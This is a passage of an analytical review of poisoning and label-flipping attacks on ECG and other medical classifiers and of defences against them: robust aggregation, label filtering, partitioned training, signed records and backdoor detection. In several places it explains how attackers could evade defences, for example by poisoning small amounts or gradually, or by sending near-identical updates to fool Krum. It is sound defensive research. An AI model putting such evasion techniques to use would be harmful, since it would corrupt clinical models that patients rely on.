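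This explains only part of the collapse. With two malicious clients, 60% of the labels are still correct, so a classifier trained on the pooled data should still recognise clear beats. Experiments on images suggest that averaging makes the damage worse. In *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025), 40 of 100 clients swapped the labels of handwritten digits in pairs, such as 0 with 1. The model trained with ordinary averaging was only about 50% accurate, although handwritten digits are rarely ambiguous. On small colour photographs, accuracy was 74.3% with 10% of clients malicious, 61.0% with 30% and 44.2% with 40%.

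One possible reason is that false labels from malicious clients produce larger corrections to the model than honest labels do. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the correction to each output of the network depends on p − y, where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. If the classifier gives the true type a probability of 0.9, an honest label produces a correction of size 0.1 and a false one a correction of size 0.9. If the server averaged the clients' models after every small training step, these corrections would balance at a probability of 0.6, and the classifier would still choose the true type. Clients usually train for longer between averages, and the corrections can then balance at a different probability.

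Zahir-Ismail and Shukla attribute the greater damage in the three-layer version to the extra layer under the attacker's control. This is doubtful because, as they describe it, both servers average their part of the network in each round. Together, the two averages should be much the same as an average of complete networks, wherever the network is divided. The gap between 86.99% and 75.00% may therefore be largely chance variation between training runs, and they report only one figure for each condition.

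### Results for each beat type

The study's preprint, Ismail and Shukla's *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (2023), lists sensitivity by beat type. After the untargeted attack on the two-layer version, the classifier recognised 97% of the beats in "category 3" but only 5% to 55% of each other type. Only 10% of the beats it classified as category 3 belonged there, so category 3 was almost certainly the false label used in the attack. However, the stated rule was to use the type with the highest test accuracy as the false label, and the clean classifier had recognised category 3 worst, at 50%.

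The targeted attack lowered accuracy by less than six percentage points but cut sensitivity to category 1 from 99% to 15%. If the categories follow the order the preprint lists the beat types in, category 1 is left bundle branch block.

These figures may be unreliable because they do not agree with the overall accuracies. The sensitivities after the targeted attack can average 83.19% only if most test beats belong to category 4. Accuracy after the untargeted attack would then be at least 46%, not 33.87%.

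The preprint's description of the targeted attack is also inconsistent. According to the text, only the attacked type receives false labels, but the pseudocode also relabels all other beats as the attacked type. The results fit the pseudocode better in one respect, since the number of beats wrongly classified as category 1 rose about 2.5 times.

### What the design leaves open

Zahir-Ismail and Shukla do not mention splitting the data by patient. Random selection would have put beats from the same people in the training and test sets, and probably on most of the clients. When a malicious client mislabelled a patient's beats, honest clients would have held correctly labelled beats from the same patient. Real hospitals mostly have different patients, so the experiment is a poor guide to how well a joint classifier would work on new patients.

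One malicious hospital among fifty of equal size would control 2% of the data, far below the 20% that a single client controlled in this experiment.

The attacker would also need a way to learn the joint classifier's accuracy on each type. Every client receives the averaged first layers in each round but does not see the server's layers.

### Replacing the average

Robust aggregation replaces the ordinary average of clients' updates with a rule that limits the influence of extreme ones. The median takes the middle value for each parameter, and the trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest.

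| Proposed changes | Mean | Trimmed mean, one value cut from each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −3.0, −3.0, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | −0.60 | −0.37 | 0.9 |

The trimmed mean fails in the second row because one malicious value remains after trimming. *KeTS* (2025), a paper on a newer defence, notes that the server must remove at least as many values from each end as there are attackers. With two attackers among five clients, removing two values from each end leaves only the median.

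*Security Analysis of a Federated Learning Framework for Medical Image-to-Image Translation* provides some medical evidence for using the median. The researchers added noise to the data of one of four imaging centres. Under ordinary averaging, poisoning harmed the joint model most when the affected centre was one of those with the most patients. Using the median instead often brought the error back to what it was without poisoning.

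Krum is a rule that keeps a single client's update. With N clients and at most f attackers, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its N − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*).

With five clients and two attackers, each update's total includes only the distance to its nearest neighbour. Two malicious clients that sent almost identical updates would therefore have the smallest totals, and the server would adopt one of their updates. Clients that use the same false label might produce such a pair unintentionally.

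Krum can work well against a single attacker. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tested backdoors in a four-client system that used engine sensors. The attack succeeded 94.9% of the time under ordinary averaging, 49.8% under the median and 6.4% under Krum. The trimmed mean gave the same result as the median because, with four clients, both average the two middle values.

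Kritharakis and colleagues propose that the server test every client's update on a small set of trusted recordings, divide the clients into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and average only the updates from the low-loss group. This can work even when most clients are malicious. But the server also divides the clients when there is no attacker, so it may exclude an honest hospital whose patients differ from those in the trusted set.

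### Honest hospitals with unusual patients

Real ECG collections differ enough to make this a serious problem. In *Label-Aware Federated Learning Improves ECG Classification in Heterogeneous Hospital Settings*, Dege and Hoog Antink treated three public collections as clients and included no attacker. About 88% of the recordings in PTB-XL showed a normal rhythm. In the CPSC collection, about 48% showed complete right bundle branch block and 33% atrial fibrillation. In the Georgia collection, 42% had an abnormal T wave.

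An honest update from CPSC could resemble one from a client that had relabelled normal recordings as bundle branch block. A median over three clients would also discard CPSC's value wherever it was the most extreme, which is likely for the parameters that matter most to CPSC's common diagnoses. More generally, Jebreel and colleagues say that medians and trimmed means perform worse when clients' data differ, because these rules discard most of the information.

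Excluding CPSC would leave its patients with a worse classifier, since its AUROC was 0.863 when it trained alone and 0.942 with the best form of joint training. Georgia's AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.923 even with the best form, so a hospital whose results get worse after joining cannot conclude that a partner is malicious.

PTB-XL held 68% of the recordings. Under an average weighted by size, an attacker there would outweigh the other two clients combined.

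### Judging clients by their mix of diagnoses

AntiFLipper is meant to distinguish malicious clients from unusual ones. Each client reports how many examples it has with each label and how many of these the joint classifier gets right. The server combines the reports to estimate the classifier's accuracy for each label, then calculates the accuracy it would expect from each client's mix of labels. The server reduces its trust in a client whose reported accuracy is much lower than expected.

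Suppose a joint classifier labels every beat as either normal or supraventricular, and correctly labels 95% of normal beats and 60% of supraventricular beats. The table shows the reports that four invented clients would send.

| Client | Expected accuracy | Reported accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, 90% normal beats | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0 |
| Honest, 50% normal beats | 77.5% | 77.5% | 0 |
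| 50% normal beats, all labels swapped | 77.5% | 22.5% | −55 |
| 97.5% normal beats, the rest relabelled normal | 95.0% | 93.6% | −1.4 |

Checking reported accuracy alone would cast suspicion on the second client, which is honest. The correction removes that suspicion and exposes the third client. The fourth client has removed a whole diagnosis from its data, but its reported accuracy is only 1.4 points below the expected figure, a gap that could easily be mistaken for chance.

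Clients can also falsify their reports, so AntiFLipper compares the direction in which each client changes the last layer with the median direction. It excludes a client only after repeated warnings and never excludes more than 40% of clients.

Rahman and colleagues tested AntiFLipper on images only. On photographs divided somewhat unevenly among 20 clients, eight of them malicious, it reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 57.9% for the median and 44.2% for ordinary averaging. It detected every attacker and excluded no honest client. When the mix of labels differed strongly between clients and none were malicious, AntiFLipper again excluded no clients, while a version that used uncorrected accuracy reports excluded an average of 18.3 of the 20.

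The method failed when clients differed strongly and some reports were false. It then found only one of 24 attackers over three runs, and its accuracy was no better than that of ordinary averaging. If attackers hold most of the examples with a certain label, their reports largely determine the expected accuracy for that label. A hospital that treats most of a region's patients with a rare heart condition would have the same influence over the expected accuracy for that condition. The reports would also reveal each hospital's mix of diagnoses to the server, which some hospitals might not accept.

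### A defence tested on ECGs

The closest test on physiological signals comes from Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*. They divided MIT-BIH heartbeats among two honest devices and one malicious device. The server trained a reference network on trusted public data, and a one-class SVM learned the network's normal internal activity. The server then loaded each device's parameters into the network, ran it on trusted test beats and rejected the device if the activity looked abnormal for more than 25% of them.

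The malicious device scored 100% when it flipped labels at random, added noise, or did both, and 47.7% when it swapped the labels of two beat types. The honest devices scored between 10.2% and 22.1%, so the server made no mistakes.

However, the margin was narrow. The highest scores among honest devices came from one that had half as many supraventricular beats as the others. CPSC and PTB-XL differ far more than that, and a hospital as unusual as CPSC might well exceed the limit. The devices also received their beats at random from a database of only 47 people, so they probably shared patients, which would make the honest devices look more alike than real hospitals do.

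An attacker could also stay below the limit by changing fewer labels. Raza and colleagues acknowledge that their method would miss small amounts of poisoned data, and that many clients working together might still do damage by each adding a small amount.

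## Finding poisoned data and limiting its effect

A hospital that trains a classifier on its own data can inspect every recording and label, unlike the central server in federated learning. The hospital can remove suspicious examples, correct their labels or train in a way that limits their influence. Each defence requires the hospital to trust something, such as most of the labels, the staff who entered them or a small set of checked recordings.

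### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 100 of 10,000 recordings are poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones. Fewer than one flagged recording in six is poisoned, even though the detector judges 95% of all recordings correctly. If r is the poisoning rate, c the share of poisoned recordings caught and f the share of clean recordings flagged, the share of alarms that are true is:

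rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

The same detector looks very different at other poisoning rates.

| Poisoned, of 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 500 | 2% |
| 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

Tests on heavily poisoned data make a detector look more useful than it would be against an attacker who changes 1% of a dataset.

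The hospital could discard all 585 flagged recordings without checking them. This would leave only ten poisoned recordings but also remove 5% of the good data. Detectors tend to flag unusual recordings, including those of rare diseases. If 50 of the clean recordings showed a rare rhythm and the detector flagged 40 of them, discarding the flagged data would remove most of the examples the classifier could use to learn that rhythm.

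### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

When an attacker flips the label of a clear case, the false label disagrees with the labels of similar recordings. Paudice and colleagues use this disagreement to correct labels:

1. Take one training recording and find the k others most similar to it.
2. Find the most common label among those k, and the share that have it.
3. If the share is at least η, a threshold between 0.5 and 1, give the recording that label. Otherwise leave its label alone.
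4. Do this for every recording, and if necessary repeat the process until no label changes.

After the team's greedy attack flipped 20% of the labels, relabelling brought the error back close to its original level for breast cancer and spam, and slightly above it for handwritten digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse. The team set η to 0.5 and chose k by testing on 100 examples that the attacker could not change. The training set also had 100 examples, so a hospital with that many trusted examples could train on them instead.

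Paudice and colleagues expect the algorithm to change a similar share of genuine labels in both classes, so that these errors do little harm. The shares are unlikely to be similar when one class is rare. Suppose 100 similar heartbeats are all correctly labelled, 80 as normal and 20 as supraventricular. If each beat's nine nearest neighbours are a random draw from this group, the algorithm relabels nearly all 20 supraventricular beats as normal and only about two normal beats as supraventricular. The share labelled supraventricular falls from 20% to 2%. A classifier with a cut-off of 0.5 would call the whole group normal with either set of labels, but a hospital that investigates anything above 10% would now miss the patients with supraventricular beats.

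Relabelling can itself make correct labels wrong, as an attacker might. In the Oxford voice dataset, each of the eight healthy speakers has about six recordings. Suppose one speaker with six recordings sounds more like the patients than like the other healthy speakers. With k = 11, the neighbours of each of this speaker's recordings are the speaker's other five and six from patients, so the algorithm relabels all of the speaker's recordings as "Parkinson's".

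The opposite problem arises when all of a patient's segments share a false diagnosis. These segments are mostly one another's nearest neighbours, so the algorithm changes nothing. Developers could exclude a patient's own segments from the vote, which would expose some false diagnoses but leave the unusual healthy speaker with no support.

### Filtering by cross-validation

Developers can also check each label with classifiers that have not trained on it. Li, Cui and Wang (2017), in *Identifying the Mislabeled Training Samples of ECG Signals using Machine Learning*, tried this on 5,100 heartbeats of six types from the MIT-BIH database. They flipped between 5% and 40% of the labels at random and divided the beats into ten parts. They trained five different classifiers on nine parts, used them to label the tenth, and repeated this until every beat had a label from each classifier. They then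 removed beats if too many of these labels differed from the recorded one.

Filtering worked best when it required the predictions of four of the five classifiers to differ from a label. The table shows the results, with the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the data before and after filtering. With no flipped labels, its accuracy was 97.5%.

| Labels flipped | False labels | Found | Correct labels removed | Accuracy unfiltered | Accuracy filtered |
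|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 255 | 239 | 95 | 96.6% | 97.3% |
| 10% | 510 | 474 | 98 | 95.0% | 96.8% |
| 20% | 1,020 | 825 | 87 | 87.8% | 95.5% |
| 30% | 1,530 | 1,216 | 128 | 77.5% | 92.2% |
| 40% | 2,040 | 1,207 | 228 | 64.2% | 78.2% |

Filtering kept accuracy within two percentage points of the clean result at flip rates up to 20%. Li and colleagues report similar recoveries for two other classifiers, but those classifiers were only 73% and 75% accurate on clean data, and labeling every test beat normal would have been 72.5% accurate.

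Requiring more votes to flag a label removes fewer correct labels but misses more false ones. At a flip rate of 5%, requiring three of the five votes found 251 of the 255 false labels but also removed 622 correct ones. Requiring all five found 227 false labels and removed only 40 correct ones.

The study does not show which correctly labelled beats the filter removed. Atrial premature beats were the rarest type, with only 100 in the training set. At a flip rate of 10%, 90 of them kept their correct label. The filter removed 98 correctly labelled beats in all, which could have included all 90. That loss could have had little effect on overall accuracy, because atrial premature beats made up only 0.8% of the test set.

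The conditions also favoured the filter. The training and test beats came from the same 20 patients, so a beat with a false label usually had many correctly labelled beats from the same patient in the other nine parts. The labels were also flipped at random. If an attacker instead relabelled 51 of the 100 atrial premature beats as normal, which is 1% of the training set, the classifiers would mostly learn that such beats are normal. Their predictions would then match the false labels and contradict the 49 correct ones.

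Later methods use probabilities instead of votes. The best known is confident learning, which flags an example when a model that did not train on it gives an unusually high probability to a class other than its label. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared confident learning with a human review of 40,000 scanned documents. The review found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the documents, while confident learning estimated 2% to 6%, depending on the model. With its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong labels. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) notes that confident learning misses many wrong labels, particularly when label noise has already weakened the classifier it relies on.

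A newer method works from the finished model, without training extra ones. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that the method checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds, while confident learning needed about 23 minutes on a graphics processor. The method also separated wrong labels from right ones better in every run where some classes were more likely than others to receive false labels.

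The review by Wei and colleagues describes other warning signs that medical researchers use, including a high training loss, disagreement between models, and a label that differs from the rest of the recording's cluster. All of these also pick out difficult but genuine cases. In *Using Explainability as a Training-Time Reliability Signal for Efficient ECG Classification*, Dangeti, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to tell such cases from bad data. They measured whether a network based its answer on one small part of the trace or on scattered parts, and left difficult recordings out of most of the training when the network relied on scattered parts.

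The method improved results on three ECG collections, but the team did not test it on deliberately false labels. It might handle flipped labels badly. A clear premature beat labelled "normal" counts as difficult, because the network gives that label a low probability, and the evidence for a premature beat lies in a small part of the trace. The method would therefore keep the beat and concentrate training on its false label.

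### Training on separate parts of the data

A hospital can also leave suspicious data in the training set and limit its effect on the classifier. The developers split the training set into N separate parts, train one model on each and take a majority vote. Since each recording belongs to only one part, changing it can change at most one vote. If 33 models vote 25 to 8 for "sick", an attacker has to change at least nine votes to reverse the result, which requires changing at least one recording in each of nine parts.

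The guarantee holds only if all of a patient's segments go to the same model. If developers assign segments at random, one patient's false diagnosis ends up in every model's training data. Splitting also leaves each model with little data. Dividing Aggul's 121 children among 33 models would leave each model with fewer than four children on average, and some models would probably have no example of a rare disease.

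Bena, Anisetti and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting machine learning from poisoning attacks*, tried to improve on random splitting. They scored each training example for signs of poisoning, such as lying close to the decision boundary or far from other examples with its label. One version sent all the riskiest examples to a single model, which the others could outvote. The tests used spam emails and musk molecules, not physiological signals, and flipped between 2% and 11% of labels, all from one class to the other. The table gives the average recall (sensitivity).

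| Training | Spam | Musk |
|---|---|---|
| One model on the poisoned data | 0.804 | 0.793 |
| One model, all poisoned examples removed | 0.874 | 0.841 |
| Several models, all poisoned examples sent to one | 0.845 | 0.722 |

The last two rows assume that the defender knows exactly which examples are poisoned. Even then, splitting the musk data did more harm than the attack. The dataset was small, and the poisoned examples came from a few clusters, so most of the models lost nearly all their examples from those clusters. Examples of a rare disease could form such a cluster.

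On the spam data, where the defender had to estimate the risk, the best version raised recall by an average of 0.020 over a single model, compared with 0.014 for a split that ignored risk. The gain was 0.047 at poisoning rates of 6% or more, but at lower rates the risk-based versions did slightly worse on average than a single model. Bena and colleagues used different risk thresholds for their two attacks. A hospital would not know which attack to prepare for, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

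### Signed records

Unlike these methods, signed records can show who changed a label and when. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing a single voltage in an ECG gives a completely different code. A person or device uses a secret key to create a digital signature for a file, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its American, Australian, British and New Zealand partners, recommends signing the original data and having anyone who changes it sign the new version. A log whose entries nobody can edit or delete records the history. Before each training run, the developers check the log's certificate and stop if the check fails. Filtering or rescaling an ECG changes its hash, so any processed copy that the hospital keeps needs its own log entry.

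These checks would detect changes made to a recording on its way to the server, or unauthorised edits to a label. They would miss a false label from an authorised annotator, because the signature is genuine, and a signal that the sensor distorts before signing it. The NSA cites a similar limit for content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and cannot by themselves establish that its content is true.

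If a hospital discovers that a technician entered a false diagnosis, it can use the log to find every other label from that technician, review them and retrain without the bad ones. It can also compare annotators, but Ding and colleagues point out that unconscious bias or a misunderstanding of the labelling rules can push an honest annotator's errors in one direction.

The guidance also suggests that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to come from ordinary changes in the data, and abrupt changes from an attack. An attacker could therefore avoid suspicion by poisoning the data gradually, as in Abtahi's scenario of scripted clinic visits.

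### Detecting spliced ECGs

Someone who wears a heart monitor can tamper with the signal before it is signed, perhaps to hide a heart condition from an employer or insurer. Deshpande, Getnet and Dargie (2025), in *Detection of Tampering in Wireless Electrocardiogram Using Hybrid Machine Learning*, tested whether a neural network could detect this. They recorded ECGs from 54 people during seven activities, such as sitting and running, and cut the recordings into four-second segments. In half of the segments, they replaced part of the signal with another person's ECG from the same activity, smoothing each join over about a hundredth of a second.

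The best network was correct 98.5% of the time when half the segment came from one person and half from another, and at least 99.8% of the time when the segment contained several inserted pieces. Because accuracy rose with the number of joins, the network may have been detecting the joins rather than the second person's heartbeat. If so, it would probably miss changes without joins, such as an added tone or a smooth computed perturbation. To detect segments that had been replaced entirely, Deshpande and colleagues built a separate network that checks whether the heartbeat belongs to the right person.

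The reported figures imply that the best network wrongly flagged about 0.5% of untouched segments. A day of recording contains about 31,000 of these overlapping segments, so an untouched recording from one patient would set off more than 150 false alarms a day. Real patients might set off more, because the volunteers were mostly young, and most of those whose health was reported were healthy. In someone with an arrhythmia, a genuine abnormal beat can look as if it came from another person.

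The detector does not use the diagnosis label, so it cannot detect when an unaltered ECG is relabelled from "atrial fibrillation" to "normal". The table compares the detector with signed records and with label filters such as cross-validation.

| Attack | Signed records | Splice detector | Label filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearer splices the ECG before signing | Miss it | Often catches it | Catches it only if the signal no longer fits its label |
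| Intruder splices the ECG after signing | Catch it | Often catches it | Catches it only if the signal no longer fits its label |
| Intruder edits a label in the database | Catch it | Misses it | Often catches it |
| Authorised annotator flips scattered labels | Miss it | Misses it | Often catches it |
| Authorised annotator gives all of a patient's segments a false label | Miss it | Misses it | Usually misses it |

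### The cost of expert review

Someone has to check whether each flagged recording is actually poisoned. If two doctors each spend two minutes on every one of the 585 flagged recordings in the earlier example, the review takes 39 hours. Checking all 10,000 recordings this way would take 667 hours. Even the shorter review would take far longer if the recordings were overnight sleep studies.

Published ECG projects show roughly how much work labelling takes. For *A community effort to assess and improve computerized interpretation*, two technicians and two doctors labelled 15,357 ECGs, and each recording needed both a technician's reading and a doctor's review. *Quantifying deep neural network uncertainty for atrial fibrillation detection with limited labels* describes a test set of 984 segments from intensive care. Two doctors labelled the segments and agreed with a kappa of 0.81, and a third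 settled disagreements. The doctors could decline to name a rhythm, and when they did, it was nearly always because the signal was too noisy or unclear.

Checking a random sample of labels takes less work than reviewing them all. If 1% of labels are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If 0.2% are false, which could be enough to erase a very rare disease from the labels, the sample has to be about 1,500 for the same chance. However, a false label does not prove there was an attack, especially in fields such as sleep scoring, where experts often disagree.

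Experts are also much better at checking labels than at spotting altered signals. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that human inspectors beat automatic methods at finding photographs with false labels but did little better than chance when an attacker had altered only the image. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) found that inspectors missed over 86% of such images. Doctors might do better or worse with ECGs, depending on how smooth the alteration is.

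Many automatic defences use a small set of trusted examples as a reference, so they can fail if that set contains undetected poison. Zeng and colleagues tested one detector that caught 99.95% of poisoned images when all 100 reference images were clean, but only 3.1% when one of them was poisoned. A training method designed for flipped labels was less sensitive to errors in its reference set. With 20 wrong labels among its 100 reference images, its accuracy fell from 91% to 82%, still above the 70% without any defence.

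Han and colleagues also use confirmed poisoned examples as a reference, comparing each training image with both clean and poisoned examples. On one standard photograph dataset, their method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every attack without a trigger, while discarding less than 2% of the training data. Nobody appears to have tried this on physiological signals, but the result is a reason for reviewers to keep any poisoned recordings they find.

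### A separate, expert-checked test set

Experts can check a small test set much more thoroughly than a whole training set. The test patients should not appear in the training data, and the people who can edit the training labels should not be able to edit the test labels. The results should include the sensitivity for each diagnosis.

A test set of this kind can reveal an attack even if no poisoned recordings are identified. In the earlier worked example, one-way flips cut sensitivity from 75% to 45%. With 50 sick people in the test set, the margin of error around 75% is about 12 percentage points, so the drop would be obvious. With ten sick people, the margin is 27 points, and the drop could be hard to distinguish from chance.

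For a rare disease, the hospital has to seek out patients who have it. At the ratio of 471 to one in the Wolff-Parkinson-White study, a random sample would need about 23,600 recordings to include 50 with the condition. Adding known patients makes overall accuracy unrepresentative, but sensitivity and specificity remain meaningful.

*Leveraging ECG foundation models in critical care* shows why experts need to check the test labels. The researchers added recordings with unverified labels from an Amsterdam hospital to their training data, then tested the classifier on two sets from the same hospital. The F1 score for atrial fibrillation rose from 0.743 to 0.829 on the set with unverified labels, but only from 0.814 to 0.830 on the expert-labelled set. One likely reason for the difference is that predictions repeating errors in the unverified labels were counted as correct.

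Even a perfectly labelled test set does not reveal a backdoor if none of its recordings contain the trigger. The results for each class would probably look normal, as overall accuracy did for most of the backdoored EEG networks. An attack aimed at one patient would be just as hard to detect. Developers can add common kinds of interference to the test recordings and check whether the classifier's outputs all shift towards one diagnosis. This could expose a trigger that resembles mains hum or electrical pulses, but nobody can test every possible pattern.

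The alternative is to search the training data for the trigger. Activation clustering groups the recordings in each class by the network's internal activity to find a group that differs from the rest. Spectral signatures flag recordings with extreme values along the direction in which this activity varies most. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) combines the two for medical images. But *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) warns that methods based on outliers largely fail when the poisoned examples look statistically normal. In one of Zeng's tests, against a backdoor that left the labels correct, 94% of the photographs that a spectral method rated least suspicious were clean, compared with the 90% expected from random selection.
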